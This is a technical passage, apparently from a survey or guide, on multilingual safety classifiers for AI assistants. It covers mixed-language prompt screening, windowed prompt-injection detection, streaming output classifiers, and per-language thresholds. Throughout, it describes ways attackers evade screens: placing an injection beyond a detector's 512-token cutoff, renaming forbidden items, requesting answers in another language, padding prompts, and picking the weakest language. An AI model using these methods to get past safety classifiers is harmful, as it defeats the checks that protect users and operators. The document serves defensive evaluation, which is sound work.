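The converter can also change words that were never romanized. It might read "main" in "main entrance" as the Hindi word for "I". Span labels help protect English words, but they are often wrong, so the system should also score the unrestored prompt. Some classifiers may do better with Latin letters, as the survey by Gupta and colleagues suggests for models with a mostly English vocabulary. An operator can test this by running the same prompts through its own classifier in both scripts and comparing recall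 at the same FPR.

### The whole prompt and its parts

A classifier that reads a whole prompt can miss a short planted instruction in a long harmless text. *PISanitizer* (2025) notes that planted instructions usually make up only a small part of a long document and that many detectors are designed for short inputs. *LongPIBench* (2026) tests the effect of length by having a model review a scientific paper. It keeps the paper, attack and model the same but varies whether the model receives the abstract, the abstract and two more sections, or the full text. Attacks succeeded more often as the harmless text grew, even against defences that had worked on short inputs.

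Most of the prompt-injection detectors compared in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) cut off any text beyond their limit, which is often 512 tokens. An attacker can get past such a detector by placing the attack after a long enough introduction in any language.

Scoring each part separately helps with short instructions, but it can miss meaning spread over several parts, like the request for peanut soup. It can also remove the context that makes a text harmless. "How do you say 'forget everything I told you' in Turkish?" is an ordinary question, but the quoted words alone look like an attempt to override instructions. Splitting the text also doesn't make a weak detector reliable. *LongPIBench* tested several segment sizes, and no existing detector had an acceptable balance of misses and false alarms at any of them.

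When a prompt is split for screening, the parts should usually be sentences or paragraphs. Splitting wherever the language changes would break "What time does the musée open on Sonntag?" into four fragments, none of which is a complete question. Splitting by language makes more sense when whole passages are in different languages.

Overlapping windows reduce the risk of cutting an instruction in half. Without overlap, a boundary can split even a two-token phrase. If each window has w tokens and starts s tokens after the previous one, any passage of up to w − s + 1 tokens falls entirely within at least one window. One detector in *Passing the Test You Trained On* uses windows of 1,024 tokens with a step of 768, so any passage of up to 257 tokens appears whole in at least one window.

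Overlapping the windows means there are more of them to screen. A text of 4,096 tokens fills 8 separate windows of 512 tokens, but 15 if each window starts halfway through the previous one. Overlap also doesn't help when half of a request is at the beginning of a long prompt and the other half is at the end, so the system still needs a score for the whole prompt.

A tester can measure how badly length affects a classifier by adapting the design of *MINE* (2026), a study of defences against planted instructions. *MINE* pairs each of 694 short texts with an expanded version, and the expanded versions average about 4,000 words. Expanding each text once in English and once in another language would supply the English control that was missing from the test with Vietnamese questions, and would show how much of the loss comes from length and how much from language.

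### Scoring a single-language rendering

Translating the whole prompt into one language lets a classifier classify it in the language it handles best. The most direct evidence for this approach comes from X-Guard, which translates a mixed prompt passage by passage and classifies the English result.

Upadhayay and Behzadan tested X-Guard on 100 prompts, each with a question between two harmless ones. The middle question was harmful in half of the prompts. The questions were in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. X-Guard classified 83% of the prompts correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B, which read the original text. The margin of error on this difference is about 12 points, so X-Guard's lead is very likely real.

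Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error each system made, but the published F1 scores narrow it down. If they are averages over the safe and unsafe classes, they fit the accuracies only if each system made all its mistakes in one direction:

| System | Accuracy | F1 | If all errors were misses | If all errors were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Guard | 83% | 82.5 | recall 66%, FPR 0% | recall 100%, FPR 34% |
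| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62% | 55.6 | recall 24%, FPR 0% | recall 100%, FPR 76% |

For Llama Guard, misses are much more likely, since it also missed most harmful prompts surrounded by Vietnamese questions. For X-Guard, either column is possible, so it could be a cautious screen that an operator could use as an additional check, or a screen that would block a third of harmless mixed prompts. The operator would need to rerun the test to find out which.

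The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of translation either, because the two systems also use different evaluators and training data. Giving Llama Guard the English translations would separate these effects. Upadhayay and Behzadan also designed X-Guard's language detector to recognise this arrangement of questions, which they had introduced in an earlier paper. The test provides little evidence about word-by-word mixing, where there are no single-language passages to translate separately.

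### Combining the scores

The simplest rule flags a prompt if any of its scores reaches a threshold. Adding more scores can catch more attacks but can also cause more false alarms.

Suppose a harmless prompt has n parts, the classifier wrongly flags each with probability f, and the errors are independent. All the parts pass with probability (1 − f)^n, so

FPR = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a prompt is split into eight parts and each part has an FPR of 1%, the FPR for the whole prompt is 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7%. To keep the whole prompt's FPR at 1%, the operator needs an FPR for each part of f = 1 − 0.99^(1/8), or about 0.13%. The threshold for parts must therefore be considerably higher than the threshold for whole prompts, so the system will catch fewer of the instructions that splitting the prompt was meant to expose.

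Errors within one prompt are rarely independent. If a classifier dislikes a subject or a style of romanization, it may wrongly flag every part of a prompt that uses it. Overlapping windows also contain some of the same text. With a 1% FPR per part, these are the possible results for eight parts:

| How the errors are related | FPR for the prompt |
|---|---|
| The same prompts cause errors in all eight parts | 1% |
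| About half the errors are shared and the rest are independent | 4.4% |
| All errors are independent | 7.7% |
| No prompt ever has more than one error | 8% |

If the scores are correlated, combining them produces fewer false positives than the formula predicts. Correlation can also limit the gain in recall, because the scores miss many of the same attacks.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests DeFuse, a detector that scores short overlapping windows of a text and takes the highest score. The tests used English emails of 20 to 2,000 words, with 500 harmless and 500 injected emails at each length. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the published scores imply an FPR of about 6% at 20 words and 100% at 2,000 words. If the window settings count words, DeFuse takes the highest of 2 scores for a 20-word email and the highest of 398 for a 2,000-word email.

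The AUC hardly changed and was still 0.998 at 2,000 words. Attacks still scored higher than harmless texts, but the scores of both had risen above the threshold. The paper therefore recommends thresholds that depend on length. Even with these, catching every attack at 2,000 words would mean flagging 29.6% of harmless documents, compared with 0.2% at 20 words. They also give attackers a reason to pad their prompts, because the threshold rises with length. An operator can limit this by capping prompt length or sending very long prompts to a stronger classifier.

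The whole prompt, the parts and the rendering need separate thresholds because their scores aren't directly comparable. An operator can set these thresholds by dividing the acceptable FPR among them. For an overall FPR of at most 1%, the operator could allow 0.4% for the whole prompt, 0.4% for the rendering and 0.2% for the highest part score. The combined FPR can't exceed the sum of these rates, however the errors are related.

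The operator should then confirm the result by running harmless mixed prompts through the entire procedure. Showing that complete prompts have an FPR below 1% takes 299 harmless prompts without a false alarm, and this test automatically includes the correlations. Showing that each part has an FPR below 0.13% would take about 2,400 harmless parts without a false alarm.

With enough labelled mixed prompts, a developer can instead train a small model to combine the scores. The model could learn, for example, that a high score for one part and a low score for the whole often indicate a quotation. Its training and test prompts need the same variety of lengths and languages as the application's traffic.

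### Training a classifier on mixed text

A developer who can retrain the classifier may be able to avoid much of this procedure. Kabir and colleagues trained BanglaShield on all three written forms of Bangla together. It has only 237 million parameters and needs no language identifier, converter or translator. Its very low miss rates probably make it look better than it is, because most of the harmless test prompts follow recognisable templates. But the large improvement over training on one script is good evidence that the training data should include the missing forms.

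Gupta and colleagues also recommend including mixed-language attacks in safety training. They advise developers to filter synthetic mixed-language text before training on it, citing research on generating such text in which a smaller, filtered set worked better than the full set. A developer should mix languages in both the harmful and the harmless prompt of each training pair, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat mixing itself as a sign of harm.

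Covering every language pair in training is difficult. Ten languages form 45 pairs, before counting romanized versions or prompts with three languages, and an attacker can choose a pair that the developer left out. Training on some pairs may help with others, but the Bangla results don't test this, since the same three embedded languages (English, Hindi and Urdu) appear in both training and testing. Translating the prompt into one language requires a translator that handles both languages, but no examples of that particular pair.

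None of the work covered here compares the two approaches directly. Training on mixed text seems better for the language combinations that an operator's users write every day, because it needs only one pass and avoids translation errors. Translation is more useful for rare combinations and for hosted classifiers that the operator can't retrain. A classifier trained on mixed text still has to process long documents in windows.

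### Should mixing languages count as a warning sign?

Language mixing can be a poor reason to block a prompt even when it is more common in attacks than in harmless prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is an attack, and 60% of attacks and 30% of harmless prompts mix languages. Out of 100,000 prompts, about 30,000 mix languages, and only 60 of those are attacks. A mixed prompt is about twice as likely to be an attack as the average prompt (0.2% versus 0.1%), but blocking every mixed prompt would block 30% of harmless ones.

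Language mixing is a stronger sign of an attack in a service whose users almost always write in one language. If only 0.5% of harmless prompts and 20% of attacks are mixed, about 4% of mixed prompts are attacks. The other 96% still come from people with ordinary reasons to mix languages, so blocking mixed prompts would mostly affect harmless users. Attackers could avoid the block by writing in a single language.

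In many places, romanization is an even less reliable sign of an attack. According to *The Invisible Gap* (2026), a study of romanized Indian languages, hundreds of millions of people use digital services in Latin letters. A screening system that treated everyday romanized Hindi such as "aap kaise hain" ("how are you?") as suspicious would penalise people for using the keyboard they have.

Language mixing is also hard to detect accurately. The balanced method of Radoła and colleagues gets the set of languages wrong for 12% of single-language texts, usually by adding a language that isn't there. A rule against mixing would therefore also affect some people who wrote in only one language.

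Mixed scripts within one word are more informative, especially a single Cyrillic look-alike in an otherwise Latin word. Few people type one deliberately for a harmless reason, but copying or a keyboard error can introduce one. Other combinations are normal, as when Korean speakers add a Korean ending to an English abbreviation. A look-alike letter justifies a closer check, but the verdict should still depend on the content of the normalized prompt.

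Language mixing is best used to decide which checks to run. A prompt in one well-supported language may need only the whole-prompt score, while a mixed prompt also gets an English rendering. The extra checks delay responses to bilingual users and can raise their false positive rate (FPR), because their prompts receive more scores. The operator should therefore set the thresholds so that harmless mixed prompts are flagged no more often than harmless prompts in one language. Gupta and colleagues recommend breaking down test results by script, how often the language switches, and whether the switches fall between words or inside them. An average over all mixed prompts could hide a high FPR for people who write romanized Hindi.

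## Screening the model's output

An output classifier checks what the assistant wrote, so disguising the prompt helps an attacker less. An attacker can hide a request for a forbidden peanut recipe in role-play, romanized Hindi or a mixture of languages. If the assistant answers with a plain recipe in English, the classifier only has to recognise a peanut recipe.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's screening method, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested their classifiers on attacks altered in ways that the training data didn't contain. The output classifiers did better on these attacks than on the familiar kinds. The researchers suggest that this happened because the alterations changed the prompts but not necessarily the answers, and because some alterations made the assistant write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

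The answer may also be easier to classify than the prompt. In the Bangla tests, a classifier trained on Bangla script did far worse on romanized text. If a user types romanized Bangla and the assistant replies in Bangla script, the output classifier has the easier text to classify. However, the assistant may copy the user's romanized spelling, and an attacker can ask it to do so.

### What an answer can hide

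An attacker can also choose the language of the answer. Most disguises for an answer reduce its quality. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried two attacks that split up the request and made the assistant obscure its answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Asking for the answer in Turkish probably reduces accuracy much less if the assistant writes good Turkish, so attackers may prefer changing the language to using a code.

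The assistant can also mix languages in its answers, for instance by giving the steps of a recipe in English and the ingredients in Hindi. The tests of mixed-language text in earlier sections used prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about answers.

Some answers look harmless unless the classifier also has the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers told the assistant to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent ones. *SingGuard* (2026), a report on a guard model for text and images, lists affirmations among the things a response classifier must recognise. These are the correct verdicts for some invented cases, again with peanut recipes forbidden:

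| Prompt | Answer | Answer alone | Prompt and answer together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play that asks for peanut soup | A peanut soup recipe | flag | flag |
| A Turkish message that renames peanuts "sunshine" and asks for a soup in English | A recipe for "sunshine soup" | pass | flag |
| A peanut soup recipe, with a request to confirm it | "Yes, that's right." | pass | flag |
| "How do I make peanut soup?" | A polite refusal | pass | pass |

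In the second row, a classifier given both texts can interpret "sunshine" correctly only if it can process Turkish, even though the answer is in English. Joint scoring therefore supplies missing context, but it makes the output check depend on how well the classifier handles the prompt's language. In the last row, a joint classifier could wrongly flag the refusal because of the prompt's subject.

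### What the user sees before the flag

An operator can score the finished answer, score each token as the assistant writes it, or score the prompt and answer together. Joint scoring can happen at the end or during writing, so it combines with either of the other two. The timing determines how much the user has already read:

| Design | What the user has seen when the flag arrives |
|---|---|
| Finished answer, held back until the check is complete | Nothing |
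| Finished answer, displayed while the assistant writes | All of it |
| Each token as it streams | Everything before the flagged token |
| Prompt and answer together, in batches during writing | The earlier batches, and the flagged one if the application displays it before the check |

A classifier that scores finished answers, such as Qwen3Guard-Gen, has the most context, but the user must either wait for the whole answer or read it before it is checked. An operator could instead run such a classifier repeatedly on the unfinished answer. The Qwen Team simulated this by resubmitting the accumulated text after every 32 tokens. For a 640-token answer, the classifier would run 20 times and process 6,720 tokens in total, about ten times as many as a streaming classifier, which processes each token once.

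Sharma and colleagues measured how much harmful text gets out before a streaming classifier stops an answer. Their input and output classifiers together blocked 96.7% of 10,000 complete answers to attacks. They then took the answers that only the output classifier had caught and cut each one off at the first token that scored above the threshold. A language model judged 117 of these shortened answers harmful, which is 1.17% of all the attacks. A test on finished answers would have counted those 117 as blocked.

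The software around a classifier can let more harmful output through than the classifier itself does. In Anthropic's test with outside attackers, one reported jailbreak appeared to work on every question. It succeeded because a software error sent users up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 English words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. Operators should therefore test the whole application and record what reaches the user's screen.

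### Training a classifier to stop an answer

People usually label complete answers, but a streaming classifier needs a score after every token. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict, from the text so far, whether the complete answer would be harmful. Later in training, the prediction depended increasingly on the highest score so far, because an application can't undo its decision to stop an answer. If four tokens score 0.1, 0.2, 0.85 and 0.3, the highest scores so far are 0.1, 0.2, 0.85 and 0.85.

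Cunningham and colleagues point out a problem with labels for whole answers. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5. They address this by giving each token a weight that grows exponentially with its logit. With their setting, a token with a logit of 2 counts about 55 times as much as one with a logit of −2, so harmless openings barely affect the training.

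The logits were averaged over 16 tokens during training. If one token has a logit of 8 and the other 15 have −4, the average is −3.25 and the score is 0.04. Without averaging, that one token would score above 0.999 and stop a harmless answer.

For Qwen3Guard's streaming version, the Qwen Team instead located the token at which each unsafe answer turned unsafe:

1. They cut the answer after each token and had several language models continue it.
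2. Qwen3Guard-Gen classified the completed versions. A token became a candidate if at least 85% of them were unsafe or controversial.
3. Another model judged the text up to that token without guessing how it would continue. This step removes false candidates such as "Here is the recipe:", which may lead to forbidden text but contains none.
4. The first token that passed both tests, and every token after it, received the answer's original label.

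In use, this classifier flags an answer only when it labels two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. Human annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and the flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. Detection was harder in 569 samples that included a model's informal reasoning before its answer, where the classifier detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases.

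Rules that count tokens can work differently across languages. Two consecutive tokens may be two words in English but two pieces of one word in Amharic, so the Qwen Team's rule may give less protection against accidental flags in Amharic.

Long answers, like long prompts, give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a paper on another streaming design, counts a whole answer as unsafe in its tests if the classifier triggers even once. Sharma and colleagues found that answers averaged 607 tokens in a sample of real traffic. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a flag, the classifier would stop about 0.6% of harmless answers of that length, and more in languages that need more tokens to say the same thing.

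### The cost of streaming in each language

Streaming makes Qwen3Guard slightly less accurate, by about two points on average according to the Qwen Team. The loss differs between languages. These are strict-mode F1 scores on translated answers from PolyGuard's test set:

| Model | English | Arabic | Japanese | Korean | Eight other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, finished answer | 75.7 | 75.8 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 72.8 |
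| 0.6B, streaming | 76.1 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
| 8B, finished answer | 78.4 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 77.0 |
| 8B, streaming | 76.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 74.3 |

The smallest model loses nothing in English but four to six points in other languages. An operator who compared the two versions only in English would conclude that streaming causes no loss. The 8B model loses less in the other languages, but still three to four points in Japanese and Korean.

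In 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that a classifier that generates its verdict as text was more accurate than one that produces a score at each token. They still chose the second kind for outputs because it made streaming simpler.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The 2025 system has one classifier for the prompt and another, a streaming classifier, that receives only the answer. A language model writes the training data for both from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on the early version, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. That version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, limited to chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the assistant.

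A group can have a much higher refusal rate than the average suggests. The later version flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in a test written for specialists. Speakers of a particular language could likewise be refused much more often than average.

Sharma and colleagues included translation among the changes they made to training examples, and their grading system could recognise harmful answers in French. Their headline result is that the classifiers blocked over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% without them. But those attacks used neither translation nor any of the other changes made to the training examples, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifiers block translated attacks.

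The input classifier's instructions create another risk for multilingual use, because they require it to flag any conversation that teaches the assistant a code or a "new language", and any text it finds completely unintelligible. This is a sensible defence against ciphers, but if the classifier can't read Hausa, it could also flag harmless Hausa. An operator who writes similar instructions should state that natural languages are allowed and test the classifier on harmless text in rare languages.

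Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which first scores the prompt and then scores the answer in the context of the prompt. They used an input classifier for this without special training. They added a cascade to reduce computation. In the final design, a probe, which is a small classifier on the assistant's activations, checks every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned model, and a weighted average of the probe's and the model's logits determines the result.

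| System | Refusals in real traffic | Compute, compared with the first row | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% | 0.0089 |
| Exchange classifiers in a cascade | 0.036% | 27.8% | 0.0088 |
| Probe and fine-tuned model | 0.050% | 3.5% | 0.0051 |

The first row shows a newer implementation of the 2025 design, with a refusal rate well below the published 0.38%. If this implementation costs about as much to run as the original, the final design adds less than 1% to the cost of the assistant.

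The saving in compute is much better established than the gain in security. Attackers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. If both systems were equally secure, there would be about a 25% chance of a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier. The systems also protected different assistants, and the researchers changed half the questions for the later rounds. Context still plausibly helps, since the exchange classifier was designed for attacks that had defeated the older system.

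These refusal rates apply to classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they don't carry over to other settings. For example, Anthropic chose to flag almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. Cunningham and colleagues don't report results by language. The probe could help with languages that the assistant handles better than a small classifier does, for the same reason as OMNIGUARD, but this hasn't been tested.

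### Accuracy on prompts and on answers

A guard's results on prompts are a poor guide to its performance on answers in the same language. This table compares the F1 points that guards lost between English and Arabic in the Qwen Team's tests. The prompts come from RTP-LX and the answers from PolyGuard's set, so only the broad pattern is meaningful:

| Guard | English score on answers | Loss in Arabic on answers | Loss in Arabic on prompts |
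|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 74.5 | 30.1 | 76.6 |
| NemoGuard | 76.9 | 13.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4 | 19.6 | none (gained 6.8) |
| PolyGuard 7B | 77.7 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 78.4 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

WildGuard and NemoGuard lost much less performance on answers than on prompts, while Llama Guard 4 had a problem only on answers. The two test sets differ in content, which may explain much of this. RTP-LX contains toxic language, which depends heavily on local vocabulary.

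The choice between Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes matters much less for answers than for prompts. Switching modes changed the 8B model's scores on answers by at most two points in any language reported. The Qwen Team suspects that test designers disagree more about prompts than about answers. Judging a prompt involves more guesswork. Some designers allow a borderline prompt because the assistant may respond safely, while others block it immediately.

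The type of error can also change. In Hindi, HaloGuard's input classifiers mainly flagged too many harmless prompts, whereas Lenin and colleagues found that their multilingual output classifier missed 22.2% of harmful answers, compared with 4.6% in English. Its average F1 over 17 languages was 83.1, and the published error counts imply a recall of about 93% and a false positive rate of about 6%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the developers used the classifier's failures on this same benchmark to generate corrective training data.

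Guards for answers are also less thoroughly tested than guards for prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* covers only inputs. In a comparison by Oblakov and colleagues, all 15 guards missed a larger share of harmful Russian answers than of harmful Russian requests in clean text. But that test had only about 60 harmful answers and presented each one without the prompt, as if a user had written it. *SingGuard* uses the prompt and answer together, which is closer to how a joint classifier would be deployed. A buyer should check which format a published score is based on, and test the guard in the format the application will use.

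### Combined recall of input and output checks

Suppose an input classifier catches 70% of attacks, and an output classifier would catch 80% of the harmful answers to the same attacks. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of attacks, so the combined recall is 94%.

The two classifiers are likely to miss many of the same attacks if both are weak in the same language. Suppose half the attacks and their answers are in English and half are in Swahili, and the misses are independent within each language:

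| Language | Input recall | Output recall | Missed by both | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 98% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Swahili | 45% | 62% | 20.9% | 79.1% |
| Average | 70% | 80% | 10.5% | 89.5% |

The average recalls are still 70% and 80%, but the combined recall is 89.5% instead of 94%. An attacker who notices the difference will use only Swahili and succeed about one time in five. These two averages are consistent with any combined recall from 80%, if the input classifier misses everything the output classifier misses, to 100%, if no attack gets past both.

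Even within one language, two classifiers built on the same model or trained on the same translations may also miss the same attacks, such as those that use certain slang or concern a local subject. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with those of a fine-tuned classifier than the scores of two fine-tuned classifiers were with each other. Combining the probe with the small fine-tuned classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two fine-tuned ones. This suggests choosing two checks that work in different ways, although the data don't show whether the benefit holds in a language that both handle poorly.

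An operator can measure what share of the attacks that pass the input classifier are caught by the output classifier, rather than assume that the two miss attacks independently. On a sample of attacks from Anthropic's test, 14% succeeded when the assistant had only its own safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. An operator needs this figure separately for each language, and for prompts in one language that are answered in another.

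## Setting thresholds and limiting false positives in every language

Attacks are rare in most applications, so even a classifier with a low false positive rate (FPR) can produce far more false flags than true ones. Suppose an assistant receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its classifier has a recall of 80% and an FPR of 1%. The classifier flags 800 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so only about 7% of its flags are right. If attacks make up a share π of all prompts, then

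share of flags that are right = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

The FPR has much more influence on this share than recall does. With an FPR of 1%, even perfect recall would raise it only from 7% to 9%. These are the results for the same million prompts at 80% recall:

| FPR | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
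| 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier wrongly flags about 12 prompts for each attack it catches. In a language where the rate is 5%, it wrongly flags about 62.

### What AUC hides

Meta publishes both AUC and recall at 1% FPR for its Prompt Guard models:

| Model | AUC, English | Recall at 1% FPR, English | AUC, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 |
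| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 |

Prompt Guard 1 and Prompt Guard 2 differ by only 0.011 in English AUC. But if an operator set both to an FPR of 1% and ran them on the million prompts, and the attacks resembled those in Meta's test, Prompt Guard 1 would catch 212 attacks and Prompt Guard 2 would catch 975. Each would also wrongly flag 9,990 harmless prompts.

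AUC doesn't reflect this because it averages recall over every FPR from 0% to 100%, and FPRs below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. If a classifier's recall at 1% FPR is r, its AUC can be as high as 0.99 + 0.01 × r, so a classifier that detects no attacks at 1% FPR can still have an AUC of 0.99.

For the multilingual test, Meta gives only the AUC. By the same formula, an AUC of 0.995 guarantees recall of only about 50% at 1% FPR, although the true figure could be close to 100%. This minimum applies to the whole test, so recall in any one language could be lower. A buyer who needs a low FPR in Thai has to measure recall at that FPR on Thai text.

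### One threshold for all languages, or one for each

The same threshold can produce different error rates in different languages. In the invented example below, a threshold that gives a false positive rate of 1% in English gives 5% in Turkish. The example assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width and that 90% of harmless traffic is in English.

| How the operator sets the threshold | English FPR | English recall | Turkish FPR | Turkish recall |
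|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, for 1% FPR in English | 1% | 85% | 5% | 80% |
| One threshold, for 1% FPR over all traffic | 0.7% | 82% | 3.8% | 76% |
| Two thresholds, for 1% FPR in each language | 1% | 85% | 1% | 56% |
| Two thresholds, for 85% recall in each language | 1% | 85% | 7% | 85% |

In the second row, Turkish speakers get more than five times as many false flags per prompt as English speakers, but a dashboard that shows only the total would not reveal the problem. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), a study of classifiers that pass doubtful texts to people, therefore advises never setting thresholds on pooled data.

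Equalizing the FPR removes that burden from Turkish speakers, but the share of Turkish attacks that get through rises from 20% to 44%. This classifier separates attacks from harmless text less well in Turkish than in English, so no pair of thresholds gives Turkish both the FPR and the recall of English, and only a better classifier can close that gap.

The guard that Oblakov and colleagues built for Russian and English had an AUC of 0.985 on a Russian test set and 0.888 on an English one. Choosing the best threshold separately for each of three test sets raised the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe text by at most 0.003. The guard's weakness in English therefore came largely from how it ranks texts, which moving a threshold can't change.

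A classifier can also have a low FPR because it catches very little. Zhao and colleagues highlight the best FPRs only among guards with at least 50% recall, since a guard that never flags anything has an FPR of zero. An operator can set a similar minimum recall for each language and raise the threshold only until recall falls to that minimum. If the FPR is still too high there, the operator needs a better classifier or a milder response to flags.

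Equal FPRs are a better default for responses that users notice, although unequal FPRs can catch more attacks per false flag. Suppose 10,000 of the prompts are in Swahili and 100 of those are attacks, perhaps because attackers have heard that the screen is weak in Swahili. With 80% recall and an FPR of 1%, about 45% of Swahili flags are correct, compared with 7% over all traffic. An operator who only wanted to catch the most attacks per false flag would lower the threshold for Swahili. But Swahili speakers who send harmless prompts would then face more refusals because of what other people send, and anyone could make the service worse for them by sending more attacks in their language.

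### Choosing each threshold

To set a threshold for one language, the operator scores a sample of harmless prompts in that language and finds the score that only the permitted share of them reaches. In symbols, for a permitted FPR of α,

threshold for a language = (1 − α) quantile of its harmless scores

*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) uses this rule for detectors of hidden marks in machine-written text. It compares separate thresholds for each language with a global threshold set by the same rule on texts from all languages together.

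The rule is unreliable with small samples. With 83 harmless prompts, the most cautious threshold the data can support is just above the highest score, and the true FPR would still exceed 1% in about 43% of such samples (0.99^83). With 2,000 prompts, a threshold that flags 20 has a sample FPR of 1%, but the true rate is higher about half the time. Flagging at most 12 gives the 95% confidence calculated earlier that the true rate is below 1%.

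*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports the same statistical problem in models that act on a decision only when their confidence passes a threshold, though these models don't screen for attacks. With a threshold set on English, the error rate exceeded the permitted limit in many languages. The researchers then set a threshold for each language from 83 labelled items, but the error rate on new items still exceeded the limit in 17 of 51 languages. When they repeated this with 200 random splits of the data, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of cases on average.

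An operator who can't collect enough prompts in a language can leave a margin when setting the threshold in English. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set a threshold on 1,000 items in US English and applied it to other languages and regions. Accuracy in English was about one point above the required level, so the threshold could absorb a loss of only about one point elsewhere. A screen with an FPR limit of 1% could similarly aim for 0.5% in English, but that margin would be too small for a language where the FPR is five times the English rate.

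Someone who writes in an untested language has no way of noticing any of this. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) points out that when a decision system's thresholds are validated only in English, its decisions become less reliable for speakers of lower-resource languages without any warning.

### Mixed prompts and the loosest threshold

Setting a separate threshold for each language works only if the system identifies the language correctly, and language identifiers often fail on short, romanized and mixed-language text. They are also less accurate for low-resource languages, which are the most likely to need their own thresholds.

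Suppose the operator in the Turkish example has chosen an FPR of 1% in each language, which makes the Turkish threshold higher than the English one. If the system picks a threshold by the prompt's main language, an attacker can write the attack in English and add harmless Turkish sentences until the identifier returns "Turkish". The attack then needs a higher score to be flagged.

Using the lowest threshold among the candidate languages prevents this, but it gives bilingual users the higher FPR that the separate thresholds were supposed to remove. It is better to treat mixed and uncertain prompts as a separate group and set their threshold on a sample of harmless prompts of that kind, including romanized text and short messages such as "Hotel Berlin?". An attacker can still choose to write mixed prompts, so the operator also needs to know the recall for this group.

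A screen that translates everything into English can apply one threshold to the translations, but its error rate still depends on the source language. X-Guard, for example, has a false positive rate of 1% in English and 23% in other languages. If the system scores the parts of a prompt separately, each part needs a stricter threshold, as explained earlier.

An attacker can exploit the thresholds without knowing them by sending the same attack in ten languages and seeing which versions get an answer. Against such an attacker, the recall that matters is the lowest among the languages the assistant handles well, and average recall across languages is a poor measure of it.

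The language in which a screen misses the most attacks may not be the one in which the most attacks succeed. Zhang and colleagues found that the Grok configurations gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of harmful prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. If a screen in front of them missed 20% of harmful prompts in English and 30% in Bengali, and its misses were independent of the model's unsafe responses, 4.4% of the English prompts would succeed and 3.7% of the Bengali ones. An attacker would do better in English, even though the screen catches more there. An operator should therefore calculate this combined rate for each language before deciding which threshold to tighten.

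### False positives near the policy boundary and on ordinary text

*HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes two kinds of false positive. A boundary false positive is a harmless prompt that resembles a forbidden one, such as a question about the history of weapons law. A baseline false positive is an ordinary prompt that the classifier flags because of a superficial feature, such as an aggressive tone or unusual formatting. The Chinese remark about the weather that an early version of HaloGuard flagged is a baseline false positive caused by the script it was written in.

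Reducing boundary errors requires adding more of the boundary cases described earlier to the training data, while reducing baseline errors requires adding more ordinary text. Raising the threshold reduces both kinds of error but lowers recall everywhere. An operator who sees a high FPR in Hindi should therefore read the flagged prompts before choosing a fix. If most of them are about medicines or crime, the problem is the policy boundary, but if they are about ordinary topics such as train times, the problem is with Hindi text in general.

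Bad labels probably explain few of these false positives. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their guard's apparent errors on English benchmarks against their own policy. They found that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabeled as harmful, such as a request for a joke about men. The developers were judging their own model, but they found wrong labels on only 3% of its apparent false positives.

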